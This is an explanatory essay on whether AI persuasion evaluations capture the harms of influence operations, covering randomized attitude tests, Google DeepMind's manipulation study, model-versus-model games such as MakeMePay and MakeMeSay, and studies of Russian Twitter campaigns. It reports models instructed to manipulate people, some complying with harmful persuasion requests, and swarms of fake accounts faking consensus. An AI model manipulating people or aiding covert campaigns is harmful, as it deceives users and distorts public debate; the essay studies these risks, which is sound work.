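# Do AI persuasion evaluations measure the mechanisms that actually cause harm?

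## Persuasion tests, influence operations and three kinds of harm

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an AI model can change what people believe or do. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies that build them run these tests, as do public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government organization that studies the risks of advanced AI. Usually, a member of the public has one text conversation with a model, and researchers record how far that person's opinion on one subject has moved by the end. In some versions, a second model plays the part of the person.

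Some of the interest in such tests comes from fear of organized propaganda. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) explain their experiments partly by the worry that persuasive models would help people who run networks of fake accounts or want to stir up unrest in a rival country. But researchers who study propaganda campaigns are also concerned with harms other than changed opinions. A campaign may drive two groups further apart, give people a false idea of what their neighbors think, or wear them down until they stop voting and talking about politics. It is unclear whether an opinion score from one conversation helps predict any of these harms.

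### One ordinary test

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that is close to standard. A participant reads a policy statement and rates her agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then picks her conversation partner at random. In the treatment group, she exchanges two to ten rounds of messages with a persuader, which in the condition relevant here is an AI model instructed to win her over. She then rates the statement again. People in the control group give the same two ratings, but in between they chat with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic.

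Suppose the statement is that cities should charge drivers to enter the center, and a participant rates it 40 before the conversation and 52 after. The twelve-point change may not be the model's effect, because people give different answers to the same question fifteen minutes apart for other reasons. Her first answer might have been hasty, she might have had time to think, or she might have guessed what the researchers hope to see. To know the model's effect on her, we would need to know what her second rating would have been without the conversation, which we can't observe.

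Comparing groups gets around the problem. A computer does the equivalent of tossing a coin for each participant, and since the toss has nothing to do with age, party or stubbornness, the two groups come out alike on average, more reliably so the larger they are. Whatever else nudges people's ratings nudges them in both groups. Any difference between the final averages, beyond what chance would produce, is therefore the work of the conversation:

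*average effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group*

If the treatment group ends at 56 and the control group at 49, the average effect is seven points. Persuasion evaluations usually report this difference as the attitude shift. The control group also spends several minutes typing to a partner, but in a neutral chat, so the subtraction removes any effect of chatting itself and leaves the effect of the arguing.

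The first rating does not appear in the formula. Its main use is to make the estimate more precise. People's attitudes vary widely at the start, which makes the final averages noisy, so Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for each participant's starting attitude in their 2025 experiments.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, observe that most studies of persuasion by language models define it as short-term attitude change in a randomized trial. They acknowledge that this method is good at isolating causes, but object that it reduces persuasion to the effect of one message on one person, and that an aggregate result can hide quite different responses to the same conversation. For example, an average effect of seven points could mean that everyone moved by seven points, or that one person in ten moved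 by seventy and the rest didn't move.

Another limit is that the comparison relies on each participant's final rating depending only on her own conversation, which holds when she sits alone at a screen. Outside the laboratory, people repeat things to each other, so one person's treatment can change another person's outcome. Statisticians call this interference, or spillover, and a propaganda campaign would be expected to produce some. A campaign might also change facts about a group, such as how widely opinions vary, what people take the general view to be and how many of them turn out to vote. Adding up individual attitude shifts gives the change in the average opinion but misses these other population-level effects.

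### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

Writers disagree about what "persuasion" covers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behavior. It treats manipulation as the kind of persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. Linch (2026) uses "persuasion" most broadly in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, including deception, mass persuasion and attempts to reshape common knowledge, which is what people know that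 everyone else knows too.

The broad sense of "persuasion" is more practical for reading test results, because an attitude score shows that a person's view changed but not why. A correct statistic and an invented one can both move someone's score from 40 to 55, so studying manipulation requires looking separately at what the model wrote. That is why Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy (how often attempts at influence succeed) from propensity (how often the model makes them).

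*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* defines an influence operation as an effort to influence public or political debate and decision-making that relies at least partly on covert activity. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) instead uses the term for attempts to sway a chosen audience's opinions by covert or deceptive means. This second definition includes operations that spread true messages, and anyone can run them, including politicians who target their own citizens.

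I would not pass over the difference between "debate and decision-making" and "opinions".

A test of attitude shift at least measures the right kind of outcome when an influence operation targets opinions. But an operation that targets debate and decisions can succeed without changing anyone's opinion, for example by keeping a subject out of the news until a vote is over. *Paths to Influence* (2023) lists persuading people of an argument as one of several goals, alongside managing a reputation, moving a group to act and sowing division. It describes these operations in general as raising or lowering the prominence of ideas, and people can think about an idea far more often without liking it any better.

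A recent case shows how real influence operations can differ from laboratory persuasion tests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, very likely Russian, that the company banned. The operators used the model mostly to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community". The institute's website carried academic articles copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong names, and a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably. Some of the posts came from accounts in the institute's name and others from what looked like everyday users. The operators needed a model that could write short posts in English without sounding Russian, not one that could win a ten-round argument.

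### Harms that leave the average where it was

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the wider worry. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate toward a shared goal and adapt to the responses they get. The harms it describes include polarization, false social proof and disengagement. The following examples are invented, and in each one the average attitude does not change.

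**Polarization** happens when groups move further apart in their opinions or come to dislike each other more. For example, a town with two neighborhoods of equal size might be considering a wind farm. Everyone on the hill rates the plan 45, and everyone by the river rates it 55. Fake local accounts then tell the hill that the river people will keep the payments for themselves, and tell the river that the hill people want to destroy jobs. A month later, the hill's rating has fallen to 20 and the river's has risen to 80. The town's average is still 50, but the gap between the neighborhoods has grown from 10 points to 60.

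Researchers measure this in several ways. *SimPol* (Freire, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which simulates political beliefs in European countries, uses the variance of opinions on each issue, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the invented town, it rises from 25 to 900. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes spread from bimodality, the gathering of opinions around two peaks. Spread alone can mislead. If the townspeople's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the variance would be about 833, nearly as high as with the two hostile camps, even though there would be no camps. The review also treats affective polarization, which is dislike between groups, separately from opinions on policy. The hill and river groups could stay at 45 and 55 and still come to loathe each other, and questions about wind farms would not detect it.

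Even when the average moves, it doesn't show whether a message has narrowed or widened the gap between groups. Suppose half a population stands at 30 and half at 70, and a message raises the average by five points. It could have done so by lifting the lower half to 40, which would shrink the gap from 40 points to 30, or by lifting the upper half to 80, which would widen it to 50.

**False social proof** means fabricated signs that many independent people hold a view. Suppose 60 of 100 parents at a school want lessons to start later, and someone adds 30 fake parents who oppose the change to the online group. No real parent changes their mind, but the fake parents shift the perceived norm, which is a person's estimate of what others think or do. The typical parent's guess at how many others want the later start falls from 60 in 100 to 30, so the supporters keep quiet at the meeting and the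 school drops the plan.

Schroeder and colleagues expect attitudes to eventually follow, because they think people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence. They also point out that many voices are worth listening to only if they are independent, and thirty accounts run by one operator amount to one voice. A persuasion test can tell participants that others agree without measuring how much agreement they then perceive. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one of the eight prompting strategies told the model to show that other people agreed with the stance, but the persuasion score measured participants' own agreement, not their estimates of other people's.

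**Disengagement** is withdrawal from voting, public discussion or news, often together with a general loss of trust. In a hypothetical district, 520 residents support a loan for a new library and 480 oppose it. If 60 percent of each side votes, the loan passes by 312 votes to 288. If a covert campaign persuades some supporters that the count is rigged, and turnout among supporters falls to 50 percent, the loan fails by 288 votes to 260. A survey of all 1,000 residents would still find 520 in support.

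Lower turnout is only one form of withdrawal. In scenarios described by Schroeder and colleagues, coordinated harassment pushes journalists and politicians out of public life, and users retreat into private groups because they suspect that much of what they read is machine-made. But Schroeder and colleagues also note that platforms earn their money from engagement, so mass withdrawal would give them a reason to step in.

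### Two questions that are easy to confuse

An argument that persuasion evaluations measure the wrong thing does not establish the harms they leave out, though people often treat it as if it did. For example, showing that an attitude score would miss a collapse in turnout does not show that influence operations cause such collapses.

The evidence on the second question is weaker than the terms used to discuss it suggest. Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways conditional claims, and they acknowledge that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, although they add that its aims included sowing distrust. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020) ranks measuring impact among the greatest challenges in studying influence operations, in part because outside researchers seldom have reliable information about an operation's aims. Even so, aims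 are easier to document than effects. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), on accounts likely run from China, notes that foreign operations have long attached themselves to existing local grievances to "amplify divisions or exacerbate public distrust", which establishes a purpose but not an effect.

A test's validity depends on its use, so a persuasion evaluation can be entirely valid for conversational persuasion but uninformative about a campaign. The randomized comparison supports a claim about people who have agreed to talk to a model and do talk to it. It does not measure reach, the share of a population that meets an operation's content. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that winning people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is even harder. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that one-to-one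 tests address manipulation of groups or whole societies "only partially", and they did not assess the use of a model to produce campaign material.

A persuasion test can overestimate or underestimate how much a model would help an influence operation. If hardly anyone reads a campaign's posts, even a high-scoring model may make little difference to it. A model that argues poorly over ten rounds may still be able to write thirty short messages in the voices of thirty parents, which this kind of test doesn't measure.

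## Reading a persuasion evaluation: who is tested, what is compared, what is scored

Persuasion evaluations report their results in units that can't be converted into one another. In one study, a model moves people 12 points along a scale. In another, it raises the share of supporters by 20 percentage points, and in a third, it persuades another model to hand over money. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know who the model was trying to persuade, what the comparison group did instead, which answer or action the researchers recorded, how long after the conversation they recorded it, and what they counted as a success.

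### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues measures more than most persuasion evaluations. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each country.

Suppose a participant in India is assigned a proposal to replace all farm subsidies with one yearly cash payment to every farming household, and rates it 30 out of 100. A computer then puts her in one of three groups of about equal size. In the control group, she turns over six on-screen cards with short arguments, all on the same side. In the other two groups, she exchanges at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which has a hidden goal of shifting her opinion in a chosen direction. Under *explicit steering*, Gemini's instructions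 include particular manipulative tactics to use. Under *non-explicit steering*, they include no tactics and forbid it to deceive her or invent misinformation.

A neutral chat would be a baseline without persuasion, but the cards are one-sided, so this comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If the cards and the model both moved people by ten points, the measured effect would be zero. Strong cards may have lowered the measured effect in this way in the health studies, where people chose between two invented food supplements. The cards there looked like reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well, and the model had its weakest results. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the strong cards as one explanation. Another is that the model's safeguards on health topics made it less engaging.

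What counts as success depends on where a participant started. The woman in the example started below 50, so when the model argues for the proposal, she counts as a success only if she ends above 50. The researchers call this a belief flip. For people who start at 50 or already lean the model's way, success means moving further in that direction, which is called belief strengthening. This scoring is easy to read, but it ignores the size of the change. Someone who goes from 5 to 45 doesn't count as a success, even though someone who goes from 49 to 51 does.

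The study reports successes as odds ratios. If one in five people who read a card change their minds, and one in three people who talk to the model do, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is 2. The share of people who change their minds is only 1.67 times as high with the model. The odds ratio alone doesn't show the share in either group.

After their final rating, participants were asked to act. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition that matched their final view and give part of a bonus payment ($3 in the US) to a civic group. In the finance studies, they could ask to speak to an adviser and stake bonus money on the investment plan they had just chosen. In the health studies, they could consult an adviser or give up bonus money for a trial of their chosen supplement. The civic groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only afterwards,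 so each choice seemed to require giving something up.

The results differed by subject. On public policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on belief flips, belief strengthening and petitions, but not on donations. In finance, they beat the cards on both belief measures and on staking money. In health, explicit steering flipped more people than the cards did, while non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. The results also differed by country. Of 24 follow-up comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, so results from Britain don't reliably predict results in India.

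### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having a language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. Yet the two kinds of steering did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded on public policy.

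One reason may be that the study's measure of efficacy includes every change of mind, whatever caused it. Both versions had at least five rounds to make ordinary arguments, and those arguments may have caused most of the belief change. Some cues also seem to have opposite effects. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other people and sowing doubt about the participant's surroundings were associated with more. None of the cues was significantly related to whether people signed or paid.

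These correlations could mislead. A model might appeal to fear when a participant is already resisting, which would make the appeal look counterproductive even if it helped a little. The lack of a significant difference between the two versions also doesn't prove that they were equally persuasive. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with an earlier Google safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google had seen no evidence that the model was more effective at manipulation than its predecessor, but the average odds of belief change had roughly doubled, and the error bars were too wide to show whether the increase was real.

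Despite these doubts, the finding implies that developers can't count manipulative replies instead of testing the model on people, or assume that a low score in those tests means the model behaved honestly.

The study's omission of AI-written campaign material fits the purpose of the test. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the risk threshold that Google DeepMind has introduced for this danger, which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior "in direct human-AI interactions". The threshold would not seem to cover an operator who had a model write 500 posts for fake accounts, however well the posts worked. King also cautions that behavior in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior elsewhere.

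### Tests of political persuasion

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 models' arguments on 707 political issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 11.8 points on a 0–100 scale, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by about 9.

An older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored only 8.6. The researchers believe the two versions were about the same size, and they attribute the gap to post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a product. They estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds only about 1.6 points. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence also produced a larger average shift (10.6 points) than telling them only to be as persuasive as they could (8.3 points). A score for "GPT-4o" is therefore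 hard to interpret without knowing the version and the prompt.

The measured effect also depends on who is tested. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move participants by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. People who already agree can't move much further, so a study that includes many of them will report a smaller average. With the most persuasive settings, almost 30 percent of the model's factual claims were inaccurate.

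*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. It covered only two issues, a higher US minimum wage and cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second of two experiments, each model argued against the participant's existing view. The effect was 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4.

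Claude's 18.7 is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 11.8 from the year before. Chen and colleagues turned a five-point agreement scale into a yes-or-no measure, so their figures are the share of people who moved into agreement rather than the average distance people moved along the scale. A participant who shifts from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counts the same as one who shifts to strong agreement. The study also tested the models only on opponents. The ranking of models within the study is more informative because the other conditions were the same, and it was much the same across both issues.

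Chen and colleagues' first experiment compared AI models with campaign advertising. On immigration, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier experiment, adjusted to fit their sample. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement, against 13.6 for the models. On both issues, the AI conversations lasted about seven turns, while the videos lasted a minute or less. The comparison therefore shows which format persuades people more once they are exposed to it, but not which persuades them more per minute.

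The experiments also produced conflicting results about what makes a model persuasive. The instruction to use facts, copied from the 2025 experiments, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

Views of political candidates seem harder to shift. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2–3 points out of 100. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this is "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. In a similar experiment by the team on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic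 drugs, the shifts reached double digits, probably because most people had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. Nature Asia notes that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas the Google DeepMind study hid Gemini's goal.

### Human experts as the yardstick

The "ordinary test" described earlier takes its design from the UK AI Security Institute's study of expert persuaders. In its June 2026 version, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. Compared with a neutral chat, members of the public shifted their targets' attitudes by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI models averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments. After coaching with the AI that had beaten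 them, the debaters reached 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from how much text it produced. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to about 51 words per reply and added a similar delay, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

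This matters for influence operations, which often rely on short posts. An advantage that depends on making 37 claims in a conversation may not carry over to a post with room for one. Short AI messages can still work. The slowed-down models did as well as coached champions. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than a single 200-word message from it. The message alone therefore had an effect of about seven points among paid participants.

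### Actions, and what remains a month later

Attitude scores may not predict behavior, even for the same kind of person. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which models tried to change both attitudes and actions. The models raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence of a correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behavior. Providing information again drove the changes in attitude but had no such detectable effect on behavior.

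The expert-persuader study therefore measured one action directly. In its last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 17 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 6 pence. The donations were real, unlike those in the Google DeepMind study, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that £1 is a low stake and that the result may not hold for votes or large gifts.

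Few of these studies measure persuasion after the day of the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, researchers contacted participants again a month later and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Vargiu and Nai give a similar figure, about a third, for Lin and colleagues' election experiment. One follow-up can't show whether the effect has settled at that level or is still shrinking.

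Chen and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation, and the expert-persuader study reports no follow-up. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with 1,035 people, has the same limitation, and the researchers say they cannot distinguish lasting changes of belief from "transient compliance". Single conversations also do not imitate a propaganda campaign, which would reach people more than once. The *Talk2AI* (2026) dataset comes closer. Each participant discusses one topic with one model over four weeks, so researchers can follow the effect from session to session.

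### Tests that replace the person with a model

Tests on people are slow and expensive, and some would be unethical, such as testing whether a model can talk volunteers into terrorism. Automated tests avoid these problems by replacing the human participant with a second model.

MakeMePay and MakeMeSay are two well-known examples from OpenAI, which has since removed persuasion from the framework that guides its release decisions. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses versions of both. In its version of MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and a second model plays a target with $100 to spend. They exchange up to ten rounds of messages, and the score is the average amount the target hands over. In its version of MakeMeSay, the tested model gets a secret codeword and has 15 rounds to make the other model say it. The tested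 model wins if the other model says the word first and then, when asked, fails to guess that it was the codeword.

Neither game has much to do with political opinions. A model can win MakeMeSay without changing any beliefs if it steers a chat about breakfast and gets the other player to say "butter". The result could be useful because winning involves pursuing a hidden aim without detection, but that is a different ability from arguing about a policy such as pensions.

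Other automated tests don't measure whether persuasion succeeds. Kowal and colleagues use the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which records whether a model tries to persuade a user when told to, on topics that range from harmless preferences to terrorist recruitment. In February 2026, they reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion in fewer than 10 percent of cases on plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every such request, although the rate fell from about 90 percent to about 25 percent when they raised its reasoning setting from low to high.

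This is a different kind of propensity from the rate of manipulative cues in the Google DeepMind study. A model could argue for a terrible act without using any of the eight cues, or use several of them to promote a sensible savings plan. Because no person reads the arguments, a high attempt rate shows that the safeguards failed, but not that anyone would be convinced.

### Nine tests, fifteen models

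If automated tests all measured a single ability, persuasiveness, they should put the same models at the top. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by running nine published methods on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Fable-5.1. Besides the two OpenAI games, the methods included persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, defending a false answer to a factual question, and rewriting a text to make it more convincing. GPT-4.1-mini played the listener in every test that needed one.

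The methods score in dollars, win rates and points, so the researchers compared how they *ranked* the models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of models, and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For example, if one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, each model's rank differs by one place. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

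The average correlation between the eight methods that gave stable results was 0.25. Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Each of the eight methods gave largely consistent results when the researchers split its items in half and compared the two halves, so random noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Most of the agreement between methods came from small models, which tended to finish near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, which regulators worry about most, the average correlation was 0.00, so their ranking may depend largely on the choice of test.

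Refusals explain part of this. The comparison scores a refused task as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, so its score there doesn't measure how well it would have played. Excluding refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

Models can also refuse without saying so. In the test on false answers, a model has to write a paragraph of misleading evidence, and GPT-5.6-Sol corrected the false claim in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When it did argue as instructed, it convinced the listener 91 percent of the time, against a median of 63 percent for all models. Roughly speaking, the score multiplies two things:

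*score = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting*

For GPT-5.6-Sol, that gives 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33 percent, assuming that its corrections never persuade anyone of the falsehood. A model that attempted 88 percent of the tasks with the median success rate would score about 55 percent. GPT-5.6-Sol would rank below that model because it lied less often, even though its lies succeeded more often.

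Which of the two factors matters depends on how the result is used. The combined score describes the model as the public uses it, but the 91 percent figure applies to someone who gets around the refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can measure ability separately by testing a model before its final safety training, and they recommend reporting refusals separately from success.

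**General capability** also distorts the scores. The researchers gave each model a capability score that combined two standard tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. The ranking from a test of persuasion on social and political claims closely followed this score, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.58 for MakeMeSay, about zero for MakeMePay, and −0.57 for the false-answer test. The last was negative mainly because more capable models declined the task more often.

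Scores on two tests can therefore correlate because both depend on general capability, even if the tests don't measure the same persuasive skill. The correlation between the test on social and political claims and the one on eating less meat was 0.56, but it fell to −0.01 after controlling for capability. Capability should have some effect on persuasion, since a model that loses track of the conversation is unlikely to persuade anyone. But a new model's higher score on such a test may only reflect greater general capability.

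The comparison is limited because the researchers had to adapt the methods to a shared setup, and fifteen models are too few to settle why the rankings differ. The rankings stayed broadly similar in the two methods where they tried a different listener, but that listener was also a language model. The low agreement is good evidence against treating the nine scores as interchangeable, but it can't show which of them, if any, predicts what would happen with people.

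The table below compares the main tests, all of which score one person or one simulated listener at a time.

| Test | Comparison | What it scores, and when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, Google DeepMind | One-sided cards | Belief flips and strengthening, petitions, money and manipulative cues, in one session | Groups and societies; AI-written campaign content |
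| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No persuasive conversation | Agreement from 0 to 100, right away and, for GPT-4o, after a month | Whether people would choose to have such conversations |
| Lin and colleagues, as described by Vargiu and Nai | Ratings before and after the chat | Support for a candidate from 0 to 100, right away and after a month | Competing messages and voluntary exposure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Neutral chat; human persuaders | Agreement from 0 to 100 and gifts from a £1 bonus, right away | Persistence; high-stakes actions; speech and video |
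| Chen and colleagues | Unrelated video or blank page; campaign advertisements | Share of people who take the model's side, right away | Persistence; polarization; mass posting on social media |
| MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | Other models | Money handed over; codewords said unnoticed | Human listeners; political opinions |
| Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, used by Kowal and colleagues | Other models | Whether the model tries to persuade | Whether anyone would be persuaded |

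## Checking which harms influence operations are known to cause

Before building a test for polarization, false social proof or disengagement, it makes sense to check whether real influence operations cause them. The two best-known studies of how an operation affected the people it reached both looked at Russian accounts on Twitter and found almost no effect.

### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

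Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three waves between April and the end of October 2016, and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers then collected the 1.2 billion posts made in the eight months before the election by the accounts these people followed, and searched those posts for accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

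The campaign reached many people, but few of them often. About 63 percent of respondents had at least one Russian post in their timelines, which would correspond to roughly 32 million American users. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent for 98 percent. In the final month, the average timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favored Donald Trump.

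Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. They also said where they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton stood. Eady and colleagues calculated how much each person's answers had changed since April and checked whether the change was related to the Russian posts in that person's timeline. Looking at changes removes fixed differences between people, such as the exposed users being more conservative to begin with.

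They found no meaningful relationship with attitudes, polarization or voting. The estimates were about 0.05 standard deviations for issue positions and 0.06 for the perceived distance between the candidates. Their best estimate for voting was that the campaign *reduced* Trump's vote among the respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

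### What the 2016 study could detect

A study can miss a real effect if its sample is too small, so Eady and colleagues ran equivalence tests, which show how large an effect the data can rule out. For 17 of the 18 attitude and polarization outcomes, they ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If an outcome has a standard deviation of 30 points, that is six points, so the study is good evidence against a ten-point shift but can't exclude a two-point shift.

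The study also didn't assign the Russian posts at random, so users who had them in their timelines may have differed from other users in ways that affected how their views changed. Some may never have scrolled to the posts, so the study measures only potential exposure. It covers only Twitter posts, and can't show what the agency achieved on Facebook or how hacked and leaked documents affected the election.

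"Polarization" here means the distance a respondent saw between Trump's and Clinton's positions, not dislike of the other party's voters. The results on issue positions offer some indirect evidence about the distance between voters. The exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, so moving them further toward Trump's positions would have tended to push the two parties' supporters apart, but Eady and colleagues found no such movement.

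The evidence on turnout is weaker than the summary by Schroeder and colleagues suggests. Only one of the study's three voting measures included people who stayed home, and it combined them with people who switched candidates or voted for a third party. A Clinton supporter who didn't vote counted as +1, and a Trump supporter who didn't vote counted as −1. If the campaign had kept equal numbers of each candidate's supporters from voting, the measure would have shown no effect.

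Eady and colleagues also warn against concluding that the campaign had no effect on "faith in American electoral integrity", which they did not measure. They suggest that its largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Years of argument about Russian interference raised doubts about the legitimacy of Trump's presidency, and may have made people more willing to believe claims of voter fraud in 2020. If this is right, the damage came from the reaction to the operation. Someone who never saw a Russian post could have lost as much trust as someone who saw hundreds, in which case comparing exposed with unexposed users would not reveal the loss.

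### Contact with Russian accounts in 2017

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) did measure dislike between parties. They used surveys from October and November 2017 of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. They then used account data from Twitter to identify people whose first contact with a Russian account came between the two surveys. Contact included liking or retweeting the account's posts, following it, or following someone who mentioned it.

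Two of the six outcomes measured affective polarization. Respondents rated the other party from 0 to 100, and said whether they would mind working with its supporters or having one marry into the family. Another two measured ideology and opinions on policy. The last two, taken from Twitter data, were the number of political accounts a person followed and the share of those accounts on the person's own side. Bail and colleagues included the Twitter measures partly because contact with the Russian accounts might lead people to disengage from politics. They found no significant effect on any of the six outcomes.

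However, the main analysis compared only 44 people who had contact with 1,106 who did not. By my rough calculation, a simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest effect. A longer analysis, from February 2016 to April 2018, included 213 people who had contact and also detected no effect, but it measured only self-described ideology. The main study also took place after Twitter had suspended many of the accounts, which cut the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100.

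Bail and colleagues think the accounts may have failed to polarize people because they interacted mostly with people who were already polarized. The respondents most likely to have interacted with the accounts were very interested in politics and mostly followed people on their own side. Even for respondents who did interact with the accounts, those interactions made up only about 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

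Some evidence points the other way. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper that found changes in how often people tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's automated accounts contacted them. But those findings are correlational, and people can change what they tweet without changing their opinions.

### Propaganda on television and radio

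The evidence for effects is much stronger for traditional mass media than for social media. Princeton researchers reviewed 82 studies for a Carnegie Endowment project, and *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarizes their review. Each study compared people exposed to an operation with people who were not, and met a minimum statistical standard. Sixty-one of the studies (74 percent) looked at traditional mass media and only 21 at social media.

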